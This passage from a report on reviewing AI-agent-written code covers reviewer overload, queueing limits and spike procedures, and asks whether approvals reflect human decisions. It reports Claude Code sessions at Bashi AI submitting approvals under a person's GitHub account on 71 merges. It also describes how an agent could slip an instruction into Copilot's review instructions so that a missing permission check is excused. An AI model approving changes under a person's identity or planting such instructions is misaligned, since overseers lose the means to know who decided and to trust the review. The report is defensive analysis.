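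Reviewers also report being stricter with AI-written code. In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners and found that 43.9% said they block an AI-written change when doubts remain, while 19.4% said they block a human-written one. These answers are hard to reconcile with a doubling of silent approvals, unless reviewers lack the time to act on their doubts.

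### How a heavier load could let faults through

Researchers studied overloaded reviewers long before coding agents existed. Their numbers come from human-written code and older tools, so they are better evidence of why reviewers miss faults than of how many they miss today.

#### Speed and workload

The best-known figures on reading speed come from a 2006 analysis by SmartBear, which sold the review tool that Cisco's developers were using. It covered about 2,500 Cisco reviews and 3.2 million lines of code. Reviewers who read fewer than about 400 lines an hour found more defects per line than average. In 87% of reviews done faster than 450 lines an hour, reviewers found fewer than average. Speed may not be the whole cause, because simple code is quick to read and has fewer defects to find. But if 400 lines an hour is even roughly the right limit, one of Salesforce's 1,000-line pull requests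 needs about two and a half hours of reading, and few people can give that much time to a colleague's change several times a week.

In 2015 Kononenko and colleagues traced bugs at Mozilla back to the changes that introduced them. They found that 54% of the changes that passed review introduced a bug. The reviewer's workload and experience were both associated with whether a review missed a bug. The 54% is uncertain because they traced the bugs with SZZ, an algorithm that often identifies the wrong change. The association with workload also doesn't prove that a lighter load would have helped, since the busiest reviewers may get the hardest changes.

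A year earlier, McIntosh and colleagues had studied review coverage and participation separately in three open-source projects. Coverage is how many changes people reviewed, and participation is how actively they took part in those reviews, for instance by discussing the change; He and colleagues also measured both. McIntosh and colleagues estimated that a component with low coverage had up to two additional defects after release, and one with low participation up to five. If that pattern still holds, the halving of substantive reviews is a greater risk to the company that He and colleagues studied than the fall in coverage.

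#### Faults that are rare

People are worse at finding things they seldom see. In 2005 Wolfe and colleagues asked twelve people to look for tools in cluttered pictures. The participants missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in 100 did. In 2013 Evans and colleagues found a similar effect among radiologists. During months of ordinary screening, radiologists missed 30% of 50 cancers scattered among the other cases. Six radiologists who read the same images in a batch where half showed cancer missed 12%.

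Part of the effect in the picture experiments comes from habit, because people get used to pressing "no". Most of the effect disappeared when Fleck and Mitroff (2007) let people correct their last answer, but it persisted in later experiments with harder searches. Nobody knows how well these findings carry over to code, which a reviewer has to understand rather than just see. But a tired reviewer who has clicked "approve" many times is in a similar position to someone who has got used to pressing "no".

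If the effect does carry over, a good gate does more than save time. In the earlier example, one change in 100 was harmful. A reviewer who reads only the riskiest 10%, as ranked by Meta's model, would see about four harmful changes in every 100 reviewed, and might stay more alert. Better automated checks have the opposite effect, because each fault they remove before review makes the remaining ones rarer and perhaps easier to miss.

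#### Trust in the machine's verdict

At He and colleagues' company, an AI reviewer had examined 84% of pull requests by the end of the study, so many human reviewers could see its verdict before they started. Older experiments suggest that this can make people less watchful. In 1999 Skitka and colleagues had 80 students monitor a simulated flight, some of them with an automated aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to flag a problem, the students using it missed the problem 41% of the time, compared with 3% for students working without it.

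The students with the aid did worse because they waited for it to warn them. A reviewer could likewise overlook a missing permission check because the AI report contained no warning. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment by Mosier and colleagues in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and relied less on automation.

The timing of the AI's advice may also matter. *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) describes a field experiment in which ten developers reviewed code with an AI assistant. When the assistant stayed passive, they looked through all of the code without unconsciously relying on its first hints. The experiment examined the developers' experience and doesn't show whether they found more faults.

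### Recent experiments on reviewing AI-written code

A team deciding how much to ask of its reviewers would want to know how many faults people miss in AI-written code and how quickly that number rises with workload. The controlled experiments of 2025 and 2026 mostly test instead whether people judge code differently when they believe an AI wrote it.

The largest study is *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases* (Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues, 2026). In late 2025, 447 software engineers at Microsoft each reviewed the same four pieces of code, three of which contained planted bugs. For each engineer, the researchers randomly varied whether the commit message disclosed the use of AI and whether the code's author appeared to be a junior or a very senior engineer. Disclosing AI had no detectable effect on the ratings or the number of comments. Some engineers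 may not have noticed the disclosure, which would hide a small effect. Almost all the engineers (97.8%) used AI to write code themselves, so people less used to it might react differently.

Engineers rated identical code as better, more readable and more secure when it seemed to come from a senior colleague. Code that an agent writes under a senior engineer's account may therefore benefit from that engineer's reputation.

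Butler and colleagues don't report how many of the planted bugs the engineers found. Comments were optional at first, and some engineers left none even on code with planted bugs, although they knew they were in a study and had only four short pieces of code to read. The researchers then required at least one comment, a rule that applied to 45% of the 1,788 reviews.

Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, tracked the eye movements of 32 practitioners from 20 organisations. Each reviewed four Python files of about 77 lines, with up to ten minutes per file. People had written all of the code, but labels attributed some passages to an AI tool. Participants looked at the labelled passages for longer, by up to 60% for the more complex code. The distance their eyes jumped between resting points, which indicates how thoroughly someone reads, did not change.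 Khojah and colleagues had planted faults in the files but didn't count how many each participant found, and they told participants that their performance wouldn't be assessed.

Only one of the recent experiments measured missed errors. According to Rahman and colleagues' summary, Singh and colleagues asked 385 developers whether to accept a proposed code revision, and some of the revisions were wrong. The researchers varied the complexity of the code and whether the label named a human or an AI author. They found no clear evidence that the label affected acceptance, but developers accepted more of the wrong revisions when the code was more complex. This fits the concern about long changes that touch many files, although each developer judged an isolated revision and had no queue of other work.

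None of these experiments increased the number of changes a person had to review, so they don't show how far the catch rate falls as the load grows. The drop from 50% to 40% in the earlier examples is an assumption, and a team that wants a real figure will have to measure the drop among its own reviewers.

### A sudden spike

The load in the company records above grew over months. When review volume spikes suddenly, reviewers can postpone other work for a few days, call in help or ask the sender to stop, although these measures won't work for long if the queue never shrinks. But they have no time to change the approval rules or train more reviewers during a spike, and the backlog may outlast it.

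The maintainers of Effect, an open-source TypeScript library, went through such a spike in September 2026. Arnaldi's *Astra vs. The Boys* describes it from the maintainers' side. Kit Langton, a developer at another company, had found a bug in the library and used agents running OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to look for more. With the maintainers' encouragement, he opened 91 pull requests on the first day, 84 on the second and 31 on the third. Arnaldi's three-day total of 207 includes one from August. The maintainers merged 195 of the 207 and closed the other twelve.

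One person, Tim Smart, merged 193 of the pull requests. By the end of the third day the team had merged 174, or 58 a day. At that rate, if Smart worked ten hours a day and did nothing else, he had about ten minutes for each. He kept up by using his own agents to investigate each pull request and revise it according to his comments.

His comments show the judgement he added. When one pull request repaired a function, he asked why the library needed that function, and the agents removed it. Another pull request included 90 test cases for a fix to line endings, and he kept three. He also had to correct one fix less than twelve minutes after it was merged. Afterwards he said that the findings were good but that he "had to fix up every PR because the quality was average".

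Test machines were a bottleneck as well as reviewers. On the second day, the required checks used up the project's quota, and pull requests piled up until a sponsor supplied more machines. On the third day, Smart asked Langton to stop because the agents had moved on to obscure faults in the project's internal tools.

This was close to the easiest possible spike to handle, because the changes came from one sender who stopped when asked and the main reviewer knew the code very well. Arnaldi's final count is from 7 September, three days after the last pull requests arrived, so the account can't show how many faults got through. It also doesn't compare the spike with a normal week for the same maintainers.

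There is little other evidence on the effects of spikes alone. He et al. and Bodkin et al. report monthly or quarterly figures, so 206 pull requests in three days would look the same in their data as 206 spread evenly over a month. The Mozilla study comes closer because it related each reviewer's workload to the bugs they missed, but it didn't distinguish a busy week from a permanently long queue.

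## Matching the review queue to reviewers' capacity

A busy week and a permanently long queue both happen because review requests arrive faster than reviewers can handle them. To know how close it is to that point, a team needs to work out how many careful reviews it can do in a day.

### Measuring capacity

Capacity is the time reviewers have for review divided by the time a careful review takes. *The optimal number of unreviewed PRs is not zero*, an essay that applies queueing theory to pull requests, points out that reviewers have only the handful of hours a week left after their own work. Suppose the online shop has six people qualified to review its high-risk changes. On an average day, one of them is on holiday or dealing with an outage, and the other five can each spend two hours on these reviews, for a total of ten hours a day.

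Some kinds of change take much longer to review than others, so the team should time each kind separately. These invented figures describe 20 typical changes that need a named reviewer:

| Kind of change | Number | Minutes for a careful review | Total minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Login, permissions and payments | 6 | 50 | 300 |
| Data migrations | 2 | 60 | 120 |
| Release scripts and test configuration | 4 | 25 | 100 |
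| New packages | 8 | 10 | 80 |
| All | 20 | 30 on average | 600 |

The total is ten hours, so the shop can do 20 reviews a day with this mix of changes. If two of the package changes were migrations instead, the 20 reviews would take 11 hours and 40 minutes, and capacity would fall to about 17 a day.

The timings have to come from careful reviews. A team that has been skimming for months may find that a review takes ten minutes and conclude that it can do 60 a day. Repository logs don't help much, because the gap between opening a change and approving it includes lunch and meetings. Asking each reviewer to time ten reviews of each kind in a quiet week works better. SmartBear's old limit of 400 lines an hour offers a rough check, since 200 lines take half an hour at that speed.

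Second readings use capacity too. If one review in five sends the change back for another full review, 16 new changes a day require 20 reviews, the shop's full capacity. In *Queue & AI* (2026), a mathematical model of teams that check AI output, errors that reviewers miss similarly come back as extra work. In that model, AI can reduce the average human time per task and still make the average wait longer. The calculations below assume that the 30 minutes already include any second reading.

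### How the wait grows

In queueing theory, λ is the arrival rate, which is the number of changes sent for review per day. (In the earlier rule for when a review is worthwhile, λ stood for the value of a reviewer's other work.) The team can complete μ reviews per day, here 20, and its utilisation is λ/μ.

Little's law states that the average number of open changes equals the rate at which changes arrive multiplied by the average time each one stays open. If nine pull requests arrive a day and each stays open for two days, 18 will be open on average. The law holds for any stable queue, whatever the pattern of arrivals. A team can also use it to estimate how long changes stay open. If a team has 48 open changes and 16 arrive a day, each stays open for about three days on average.

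Little's law doesn't predict how long the wait will be at a given load. The simplest model that does assumes random arrivals and gives an average time from submission to finished review of 1/(μ − λ):

| Arrivals per day | Utilisation | Average time to a finished review | Average number open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 80% | 1/(20 − 16) = 0.25 days | 4 |
| 19 | 95% | 1/(20 − 19) = 1 day | 19 |
| 22 | 110% | No stable average | Grows by 2 a day |

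Going from 16 to 19 arrivals a day adds less than a fifth to the work but makes the wait four times as long. The formula works only when λ is smaller than μ, so at 22 arrivals a day it gives a meaningless wait of minus half a day. After 20 working days at that rate, about 40 changes would be waiting, and the number would still be rising.

The model assumes that changes arrive independently at a steady average rate, that many reviews are short and a few are very long, and that reviewers take changes in order of arrival. It also treats the whole team as one very fast reviewer. With five separate reviewers who each complete four reviews a day, the wait still rises steeply, from 0.39 days at 16 arrivals a day to 1.13 days at 19.

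The assumption of independent arrivals is a bigger problem, because one developer can run ten agents at once and submit all their work the same morning. *How AI Changes DevOps Performance* (2026), a simulation of software teams, checks its review queue against a standard approximation that allows for this. It multiplies the simple model's wait before a review starts by (c<sub>a</sub>² + c<sub>s</sub>²)/2, where c<sub>a</sub>² measures how uneven the gaps between arrivals are (their variance divided by the square of their average) and c<sub>s</sub>² does the same for review times. Both equal 1 in the simple model. If bursts of agent work raise c<sub>a</sub>² to 4, the wait before a review starts at 16 arrivals a day rises from 0.2 days to 0.5. A team whose agents submit in bursts therefore needs more spare capacity than the table shows, and 80% utilisation is a more sensible ceiling than 95%.

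The backlog from a short overload also lasts much longer than the overload. If 30 changes a day arrive for five days and the shop can review 20 a day, it ends the week with a backlog of 50. When arrivals return to 16 a day, the backlog shrinks by only four a day, so the shop needs another 12.5 working days to catch up. If arrivals return to 19 a day instead, it needs 50 working days.

### Why reviewing everything can protect less

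If reviewers pay less attention as their load grows, adding low-risk changes to the queue makes them more likely to miss harmful changes among the high-risk ones. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a team has 100 changes. Ten are high-risk, with a 5% chance of harm each, and 90 are low-risk, with a 0.2% chance each. If reviewers catch 60% of harmful changes when they read only the ten high-risk ones, but 30% when they read all 100, adding the low-risk changes halves the share of harmful high-risk changes they catch.

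| | Review the 10 risky changes | Review all 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful changes expected among those reviewed | 10 × 5% = 0.50 | 0.50 + 90 × 0.2% = 0.68 |
| Share that reviewers catch | 60% | 30% |
| Harmful changes stopped | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Harmful changes merged, out of 0.68 | 0.38 | 0.48 |

Reviewing every change stops a third fewer harmful changes than selective review and takes ten times as many reviews. This result depends on how much reviewers' attention drops as the queue grows. If reviewers of all 100 changes still caught more than 44% of the harmful ones, reviewing everything would stop more harmful changes. At 50%, it would stop 0.34 instead of 0.30, but it would take 2,250 extra reviews for each additional harmful change stopped.

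The narrow gate's advantage depends just as much on how well the team sorts its changes. If the 90 changes labeled routine each had a 2% chance of harm, reviewing everything would stop 0.69 harmful changes even at the 30% catch rate, more than twice as many as the narrow gate.

Experience at Assembled, a customer-support software company, provides some evidence that a smaller queue helps. Wang (2026), in *Code review bottlenecks*, reports that the median wait for a first review there rose from 3.5 hours in December 2025 to over 16 hours in May 2026. The company then built an automated reviewer for low-risk changes. Within three weeks of its full launch, it was approving 43% of merges. The number of merged pull requests over 600 lines rose to 3.5 times its level before coding agents, even though people still reviewed most of them. Wang attributes this to reviewers being able to concentrate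 once small changes stopped interrupting them.

That is plausible, but agents had also made the average pull request 2.5 times as long, so more pull requests would have passed 600 lines anyway. The company had no comparison group. The share of pull requests reverted stayed at 0.8%, though Wang warns that the period is too short to draw conclusions about quality.

### Keeping arrivals below capacity

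#### Cap the open changes from each source

A cap limits how many changes one agent, developer or bot can have waiting for review. If ten developers at the shop run agents and each may have at most four high-risk changes open, the queue can't exceed 40 changes, or two days of review work.

Bots that update software packages already work this way. GitHub limits Dependabot to five open version updates by default so that people can review them easily, but exempts security updates. Renovate, a similar bot, opens at most two pull requests an hour and keeps at most ten open at once under the defaults that Mend lists. Renovate's *Noise Reduction* explains that users are delighted with automatic updates at first, but often find a few days or weeks later that "this is getting overwhelming". Meta's RADAR also has a daily cap for each runbook.

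In June 2026 GitHub introduced a cap for public projects on how many pull requests a user without write access (permission to change the repository directly) can have open (GitHub, 2026). In August it extended the feature so that an organisation can set one limit for all its repositories (GitHub, *Set pull request limits at the organization level*, 2026). WooCommerce, an open-source shop system, allows three open pull requests per outside contributor. According to GitHub's *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise*, a pull request that an agent opens counts towards its user's limit. The article quotes a maintainer of AutoGPT, an AI agent project, who says the cap has made the team want to review pull requests again. GitHub is promoting its own feature and gives no figures for review queues before and after the cap.

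A company can't rely on this setting for its employees, since they usually have write access. It would need its own check that counts an agent's open changes toward the person who started the agent.

Caps also move work to places where they don't apply. GitHub's limit doesn't count drafts, so a contributor can accumulate unfinished pull requests and mark them ready one at a time. The limit covers each repository separately, so it doesn't stop someone from sending pull requests to hundreds of projects. Authors may also combine unrelated edits in one pull request to stay under the cap. Dependabot can similarly group updates into one pull request, which saves time when they are all routine, but one bad update then holds up the rest.

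#### Turn back changes that aren't ready

Before any reviewer opens a change, a program can return it to its author if it has no test evidence or is too long. Reviewers seem to want this. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners for *Who Pays the Review Cost?* and found that respondents were willing to review AI-written changes that had a limited scope, evidence beyond the automated checks and an identifiable person who would maintain the code after it was merged. Respondents were describing what they would do, so the survey doesn't show how much time such rules save.

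Some open-source projects have adopted similar demands as policy. Asterisk, a telephone software project, tells contributors in its *AI Policy* to submit only code they can debug themselves and to break up large pull requests. It may close submissions that don't comply without further review. Maintainers of the game engine Godot (2026) call review their largest bottleneck. The project bans autonomous agents and is barring anyone with three or fewer merged pull requests from proposing new features or major restructuring without permission.

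Strict rules like Godot's burden newcomers. Rahman and colleagues cite a study by Pinto and colleagues in which casual contributors accounted for 49% of the people contributing to popular GitHub projects but only 1.7% of the commits. A project that shuts them out loses little code, but it may lose future maintainers. The Godot project hopes to avoid this by steering newcomers towards bug fixes and documentation.

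A bug fix should come with a test that fails on the old code and passes on the new code. The required checks can confirm both results without a person. Assembled asked for screenshots, videos or other direct evidence before its automated reviewer could approve a change, and Wang reports that authors soon put this evidence at the top of their pull requests. But the amount of evidence means little, because agents can produce tests in bulk. In one case, Effect's maintainer kept three of 90 tests that agents had produced.

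Dao and colleagues recommend flagging pull requests that add more than 500 lines, quickly rejecting complex ones that lack a plan, and closing those that stay inactive for 14 days. In their data, agents that stated a plan were less likely to abandon a change after feedback. The plan itself may not be the reason, since agents may find it easier to write plans for easy tasks. A fixed size limit blocks large changes that are hard to split, so Dao and colleagues suggest exempting those linked to an agreed issue.

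Engineers most often respond to a size limit by splitting their work. Assembled's automated reviewer could approve only changes under 1,000 lines, and Wang found that engineers shaped their pull requests to fit the policy. He points out that merged lines rose to 2.8 times their earlier level and merged pull requests to 2.4 times, so engineers weren't only dividing the same work into smaller pull requests. Those figures also imply that the average merged pull request was 17% longer than before agents. If pull requests had been 2.5 times as long in the spring, engineers had probably started splitting their work a great deal.

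Splitting a change helps when each part makes sense by itself. But before it had the automated reviewer, Assembled regularly had stacks of 20 pull requests for one project. An agent limited to 200 lines per pull request can split a 1,200-line payments change into six parts that each meet the limit but together take just as long to read. The team should total the lines in all open changes from one task before applying the limit, and assign all the parts to the same reviewer.

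#### Approve a repeated transformation once

Google dealt with large numbers of easily produced code changes before coding agents existed. Wright explains in *Large-Scale Changes* that as the company's editing tools improved, a single engineer could easily create work for reviewers across the whole company. Google responded with a short approval process for each large edit as a whole.

The author writes a short document explaining the reason for the edit, estimating how many separate changes it will produce and answering likely questions. About a dozen people oversee the process and discuss the proposal by email. A program called Rosie then splits the edit into small changes, tests each one and sends it for review. Rosie also limits how many changes from one edit can be open at a time.

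For most mechanical edits, Google sends all the resulting changes to one "global approver", who knows what the edit should look like. The approver's tools automatically approve changes that match the expected pattern. The approver reads the rest, which usually differ because of a merge conflict or a fault in the tools. Google merges thousands of changes a day with Rosie. Chromium's *Chrome Large Scale Changes* requires a similar document and approval for a restructuring that will produce 30 or more changes.

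Suppose the shop renames a function used in 400 files, with one change per file. At ten minutes each, the reviews would take 67 hours, or almost seven days of the shop's capacity. If the reviewer instead spends two hours reviewing the renaming rule and then reads the 12 changes that don't match it, the work takes four hours.

With one approval, a single mistake can also spread to 400 files, so the team should merge the first 20 and watch them before merging the rest. The method suits a program that makes the same edit every time, as Meta's codemods do. If an agent makes the edits, the team needs a separate program to check that each result matches the approved pattern.

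Another side effect, according to Wright, was that owners of the affected code came to trust the engineers behind these edits too much and often gave the changes only a cursory review. Google now sends a change to its local owners only if it needs their knowledge of the code. The people who oversee the process also sometimes decide that a clean-up isn't worth doing. That decision matters more when agents can propose clean-ups so easily.

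#### Put high-risk and ageing work first

Urgent repairs should go first because customers are exposed until the fixes merge. Other risky changes do no harm while they wait, so the main reason to review them early in the day is that reviewers are less tired then.

Changing the review order doesn't shorten the average wait. With 19 arrivals a day, a change at the shop waits an average of 0.95 days before its review starts. If reviewers always take the eight riskiest of each day's changes first, those wait only 0.08 days, but the other 11 wait 1.58, so the average is still 0.95. Some low-priority changes will wait far longer, and their code will go out of date as other changes merge. A simple remedy is to move any change that has waited two days to the front.

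Average waits can hide this problem. At Meta in early 2021, the median change waited only a few hours for review, but the slowest quarter took up to a day longer. Engineers were less satisfied the longer their slowest reviews took. A team should watch the age of its oldest open changes as well as the median.

Knowing in advance which reviews will be long also helps, because reviewers can then set aside an uninterrupted hour. Dao and colleagues' model predicts review effort when a pull request opens, and it is much more useful for large changes than for small ones. They divided pull requests into four size groups and flagged the 20% in each group with the highest predicted effort. Among changes of 124 to 324 lines, 50.4% of the flagged ones needed a lot of effort, compared with 32.9% when they ranked by size alone. Among changes under 51 lines, only 3.5% of the flagged ones did. Some small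 changes that looked safe later stalled because the agent couldn't deal with feedback.

*Predicting Acceptance and Review Effort in Human and Agent Pull Requests* (2026) also uses only information available at the start, and tests human and agent changes both separately and together. It measures effort by the number of comments and the time to merge. Time to merge is a doubtful measure for planning because it includes time spent waiting for a reviewer. Predictions from a model trained on it may reflect how busy the week was rather than how hard the change is to read.

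If reviewers can see predicted review times, they may pick six easy changes before one that will take an hour, so someone should assign the long reviews instead of leaving people to choose.

#### Spread the load among qualified reviewers

A team can have spare capacity overall while its experts have none. Changes to login, permissions and payments account for half of the shop's review time. At 16 arrivals a day, they take four hours. If only two people can review these changes, and each has two hours a day, they are at 100% utilisation while the team as a whole is at 80%. Their queue will grow even though their three colleagues have time to spare.

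Google's Rosie estimates how well each code owner could review a change and automatically adds more reviewers if the chosen one doesn't respond. That gets changes reviewed sooner, but when two people receive the same change, each may assume the other has read it closely. A team that uses named reviewers should instead transfer the change to a deputy when the reviewer doesn't respond, so that one person is still responsible for it.

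Sharing review work is harder when some people run agents all day. Honeycomb's *Embracing the Code Review Bottleneck* describes a small team in which anyone who started reviewing tended to stay a reviewer. Reviewers had no time to write changes themselves because new ones kept arriving, while the people waiting for their reviews started more work. Colleagues in the same time zone also reviewed each other's changes faster, so everyone's knowledge became narrower. A team can break this pattern by requiring people who run agents to review a colleague's change before they submit another. New reviewers will be slower at first, so review capacity may fall before it rises.

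#### Slow the agents when the queue is too long

If the queue keeps growing after all this, the team has to reduce how much work agents start. *The Final Bottleneck* compares a review queue to a bathtub with the tap left running, which will overflow however big it is. When the essay appeared, OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent project, had more than 2,500 open pull requests.

Monperrus would drop most human review instead of slowing the agents. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) makes the narrower objection that having a person read every line limits agents' output to what people can read, and it recommends matching the amount of review to the risk. Both objections are strong against a rule that gates every change but much weaker when the team gates only its riskiest changes, because the agents can continue with everything else while those wait for review.

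The Honeycomb team deliberately kept its review bottleneck. From February, its members reviewed the plan and prompt for each task as well as the code, and the whole team took part in the larger tasks. One member writes that the team did not seem to slow down and that people knew more about each other's work, but he gives no figures and thinks some of the tests are now hard to maintain without AI. The team later dropped the full process for simple tasks because it was too heavy.

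Slowing agents delays work. It also fails if developers keep their agents running and submit everything when the limit lifts, so the limit should apply to starting tasks as well as submitting them. The shop could stop new high-risk tasks when 40 changes are open and allow them again at 20. If it used the same number for both, the agents would stop and start all day. While new tasks are stopped, agents can answer reviewers' comments or write missing tests for changes already in the queue.

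### How Honeycomb handled 70 pull requests a day

Honeycomb's engineers didn't let AI approve changes, even as their merges more than doubled. Merges reached 74 a day on the busiest weekdays, but the weekday average in June 2026 was 41.9, not counting routine bots. By then, about 70 engineers had made at least one commit with a visible trace of AI. If they had shared the reviews equally, each would have had about 0.6 a day, compared with more than three for each reviewer in the shop example. Honeycomb doesn't report review times or how evenly people shared the work, but having so many people available to review may have helped a lot.

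Honeycomb's reviewers could also reject work. The slides for the company's conference talk describe a change in which an engineer noticed that the AI reviewer had reported a fault that didn't exist. The team closed that change and merged a simpler one with 80% of the benefit and 10% of the complexity. Another slide describes a senior engineer's detailed attention as "allocated, not assumed". The company released new versions about once an hour and had one to three reverts or repairs a day.

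The growth still strained its teams. Honeycomb had about 18.5 incidents a quarter in 2024, 32 in the first quarter of 2026 and 53 in the second. Incidents take reviewers away from the queue. If an outage occupied one more of the shop's reviewers, capacity would fall from 20 reviews a day to 16, and 16 arrivals a day would use 100% of it instead of 80%.

### A written procedure for spikes

The team should agree on what to do about a spike before one happens, because nobody will have time to negotiate once the queue is full. The shop's procedure might read:

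1. The procedure starts when more than 20 high-risk changes arrive on each of two consecutive days, or when more than 30 are open.
2. The review lead on duty, or the deputy named on the rota, may pause any agent without asking a manager. Only they may restart it.
3. Agents stop starting and submitting new features, restructuring, clean-ups and package updates that don't fix a security problem. Developers keep finished work of this kind on their own branches.
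4. Security fixes, repairs to live systems and reverts continue. They go to the front of the queue and still need their usual named reviewer.
5. Reviewers postpone their own coding and spend three hours a day on review instead of two, for at most one week.
6. The lead closes routine changes that have waited more than ten days. An agent can redo them later against the current code.
7. Nobody shortens a review, waives the test evidence, exempts more changes from approval or assigns an unqualified reviewer in order to clear the queue.
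8. The lead restarts half of the agents when fewer than ten changes are open, and the rest two days later if the queue stays short.

If changes arrive at random and average 16 a day, two consecutive days with more than 20 will happen by chance about once every 65 working days, so false alarms should be rare unless agents submit in bursts. Some tools have a setting for the third step. For example, setting Dependabot's limit to zero pauses its version updates but not its security updates.

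In the earlier example, 30 changes a day arrived for five days and the backlog took another 12.5 days to clear. Under this procedure, the lead would pause the agents after the second day, when the backlog was 20 changes. If the pause cut arrivals to six a day, the shop would catch up in about a day and a half, even without the extra reviewing hours.

People will most want to ignore the seventh step. If reviewers halved the time they spent on each change, they could review 40 a day and clear a backlog of 50 in about two days. But if each change has a 5% chance of doing harm, the backlog contains 2.5 harmful ones on average. Careful reviewers who catch 60% would stop 1.5 of them, while hurried reviewers who catch 30% would stop 0.75. Pausing the agents clears the queue almost as quickly and only delays work that can wait.

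Lowering the review standard during spikes would also be easy to exploit. If people know that reviews are less careful when the queue is long, anyone who wants to merge a bad change can have an agent submit 100 harmless ones first.

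## Making each approval a person's informed decision

A short queue gives reviewers time to decide, but an approval record doesn't prove that a person made a decision. GitHub records which account approved a change, which version it approved and when. If an agent can use a developer's account, an approval by the agent looks the same as one by the developer.

### Who approved 71 changes at Bashi AI

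In *Who Approved This?*, Manji (2026) describes how this happened at his company, Bashi AI, a London startup whose software helps credit funds analyse borrowers. The engineering team consists of Manji, who is the technical lead, and two engineers. He ran many Claude Code sessions at once. Some wrote changes, one reviewed the engineers' pull requests and submitted approvals, and another carried out the merges. The sessions used his GitHub account because none had its own.

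The study covers all 786 pull requests that the company merged between 21 July and 16 October 2026. Manji links 657 of them to agents, 229 by a marker in the commits or description and 428 because they came from his account, where agents opened nearly all pull requests. The company was preparing for a SOC 2 audit and planned to use approval by someone other than the author as evidence that it controlled its changes. From 3 October, branch protection continuously required this approval and a passing check on the main branch. By the end of the study, 263 pull requests had merged into that branch, excluding a bot's package updates, and all had both.

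For 71 of the 263 (27%), however, the only valid approval came from an agent session using Manji's account. In 57 of these, the change also carried an agent's marker, so one agent had worked on the code and another had submitted the approval. GitHub still showed an engineer as the author and the technical lead as the approver.

Manji decided on some of those 71 changes himself and had a session submit his decision. He left the others to a session that he had told to look for faults. He kept no record of which were which, and both kinds of approval look the same on GitHub. The saved transcripts show that a session submitted each approval, but not who made the decision, so nobody can now tell how many of the 71 changes a person approved.

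The other 192 merges may not have been human decisions either. Their approvals came from the engineers' accounts, but Manji had transcripts only from his own computer. One of the engineers says review agents read the changes and draft the reviews, which the engineer checks before posting.

Manji directed the agents he studied, chose which incidents to record, and wrote the paper with help from Claude. He also manages the two engineers he questioned. No auditor has assessed the evidence. Most of the failures he reports are his own, which makes them easier to believe. But the 27% comes from two weeks at one very small company, so it is weak evidence of how common the problem is elsewhere.

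### Checking approvals and tests against the merged version

Manji also wrote a check that a team can run on its merge history. A merge passes if both of these were true before it happened:

1. An account other than the author's had approved the exact version that merged. This was that reviewer's latest verdict, and nobody had dismissed it.
2. The required tests had started and finished on the same version, and the most recent run had passed.

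The check reads the separate records of each review and test run and doesn't assume that branch protection was working. It can therefore find merges that happened while protection was off, or on branches that it never covered. These are the results without the package bot:

| When and where | Merges | Approved by another account, any version | Approved on the merged version | Tests passed on the merged version | Both |
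|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All branches, to 27 September | 391 | 127 | 105 | 379 | 103 |
| All branches, 28 September to 2 October | 59 | 41 | 41 | 55 | 41 |
| Main branch, from 3 October | 263 | 263 | 263 | 263 | 263 |
| Other branches, from 3 October | 10 | 10 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

In the first period, administrators could merge without approval, and most merges were made that way. Tests had passed on 97% of those merges, so a team that looked only at test results would have thought its controls were working.

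Checking the whole history took about a thousand read-only requests to GitHub, few enough to repeat every night, though Manji has run the check only once. All 71 doubtful merges pass it, because it compares accounts and can't identify who was using them. It also doesn't show what the required tests covered at the time.

### Making only people's approvals count

Manji recommends replacing shared accounts with a separate identity for each agent, but warns that this isn't enough, because on GitHub the permission that lets an agent open a pull request also lets it submit a review. The rule that counts approvals therefore also has to exclude reviews by agents.

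Giving an agent its own account can create a new gap, because the developer who instructed it then looks like an independent reviewer. When the agent works under the developer's account, GitHub treats the developer as the author and doesn't count their approval. For its own coding agent, GitHub doesn't let the person who assigned the task give the required approval. With another company's agent, the team may need to add a required check that the approver isn't the person who started the task.

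#### When Copilot approves

According to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026), since 1 September administrators have been able to let Copilot, GitHub's AI reviewer, submit approvals that count towards the required number. Copilot still only leaves comments by default. Administrators can turn on the feature, which is in public preview, for a whole organisation or a single repository, and can limit it to certain file paths. New commits cancel Copilot's approval, as they would a person's.

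In a repository that requires one approval, turning this on lets an agent write a change and Copilot approve it, which satisfies the approval rule without any person. A team may want that for button text, but it would defeat the purpose of the gate for the shop's refund calculation.

Copilot's approvals have another weakness. GitHub explains that Copilot takes its review instructions from the branch under review, so that developers can try out new instructions before merging them. An agent could therefore leave out a permission check and, in the same pull request, add "treat missing permission checks as intentional" to the instructions file. This is another reason to have a named reviewer approve every edit to agents' instructions.

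#### Requiring a person

GitHub's *Required reviewer rule is now generally available* (2026) describes the most direct way to require a person's approval. A repository can be set to require a certain number of approvals from a chosen team whenever a change touches certain files, such as two from the security team for login code. If the team contains only people, Copilot's approval shouldn't satisfy the rule. GitHub doesn't state this outright in its documentation, so it's worth testing by trying to merge a harmless change with only Copilot's approval.

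This rule can fail to require approval in two ways. GitHub's *Available rules for rulesets* explains that a team can set the number of required approvals to zero, so reviewers are notified but don't have to approve the change. File patterns also apply in order, so a later pattern that exempts a folder overrides an earlier one that protects it.

The rule works only with teams, so for a named reviewer the shop could create a team of just that person and a deputy, or list the two as code owners.

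All of this fails if an agent can use a person's account. Charlie Labs, which sells a coding agent, tells customers that GitHub can't distinguish an agent using someone's account from that person. An agent running on a developer's computer may be able to use a login saved there, so reviewers should approve high-risk changes from a device or browser profile that no agent can control.

GitHub (2022) introduced a setting that stops GitHub Actions, its service for running automated jobs, from supplying required approvals. It left those approvals allowed by default to avoid breaking existing set-ups, so an administrator should check how the setting is currently configured.

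Bashi hasn't yet shown that these measures work. Three days after the study ended, agents were still using the lead's account. Manji plans to give the agents their own identity before the audit and to disclose the agent-submitted approvals in the company's description of its controls. By the end of the study, 43 of the 71 merges had reached production, where Manji expects the auditor to look.

### Closing the other gaps

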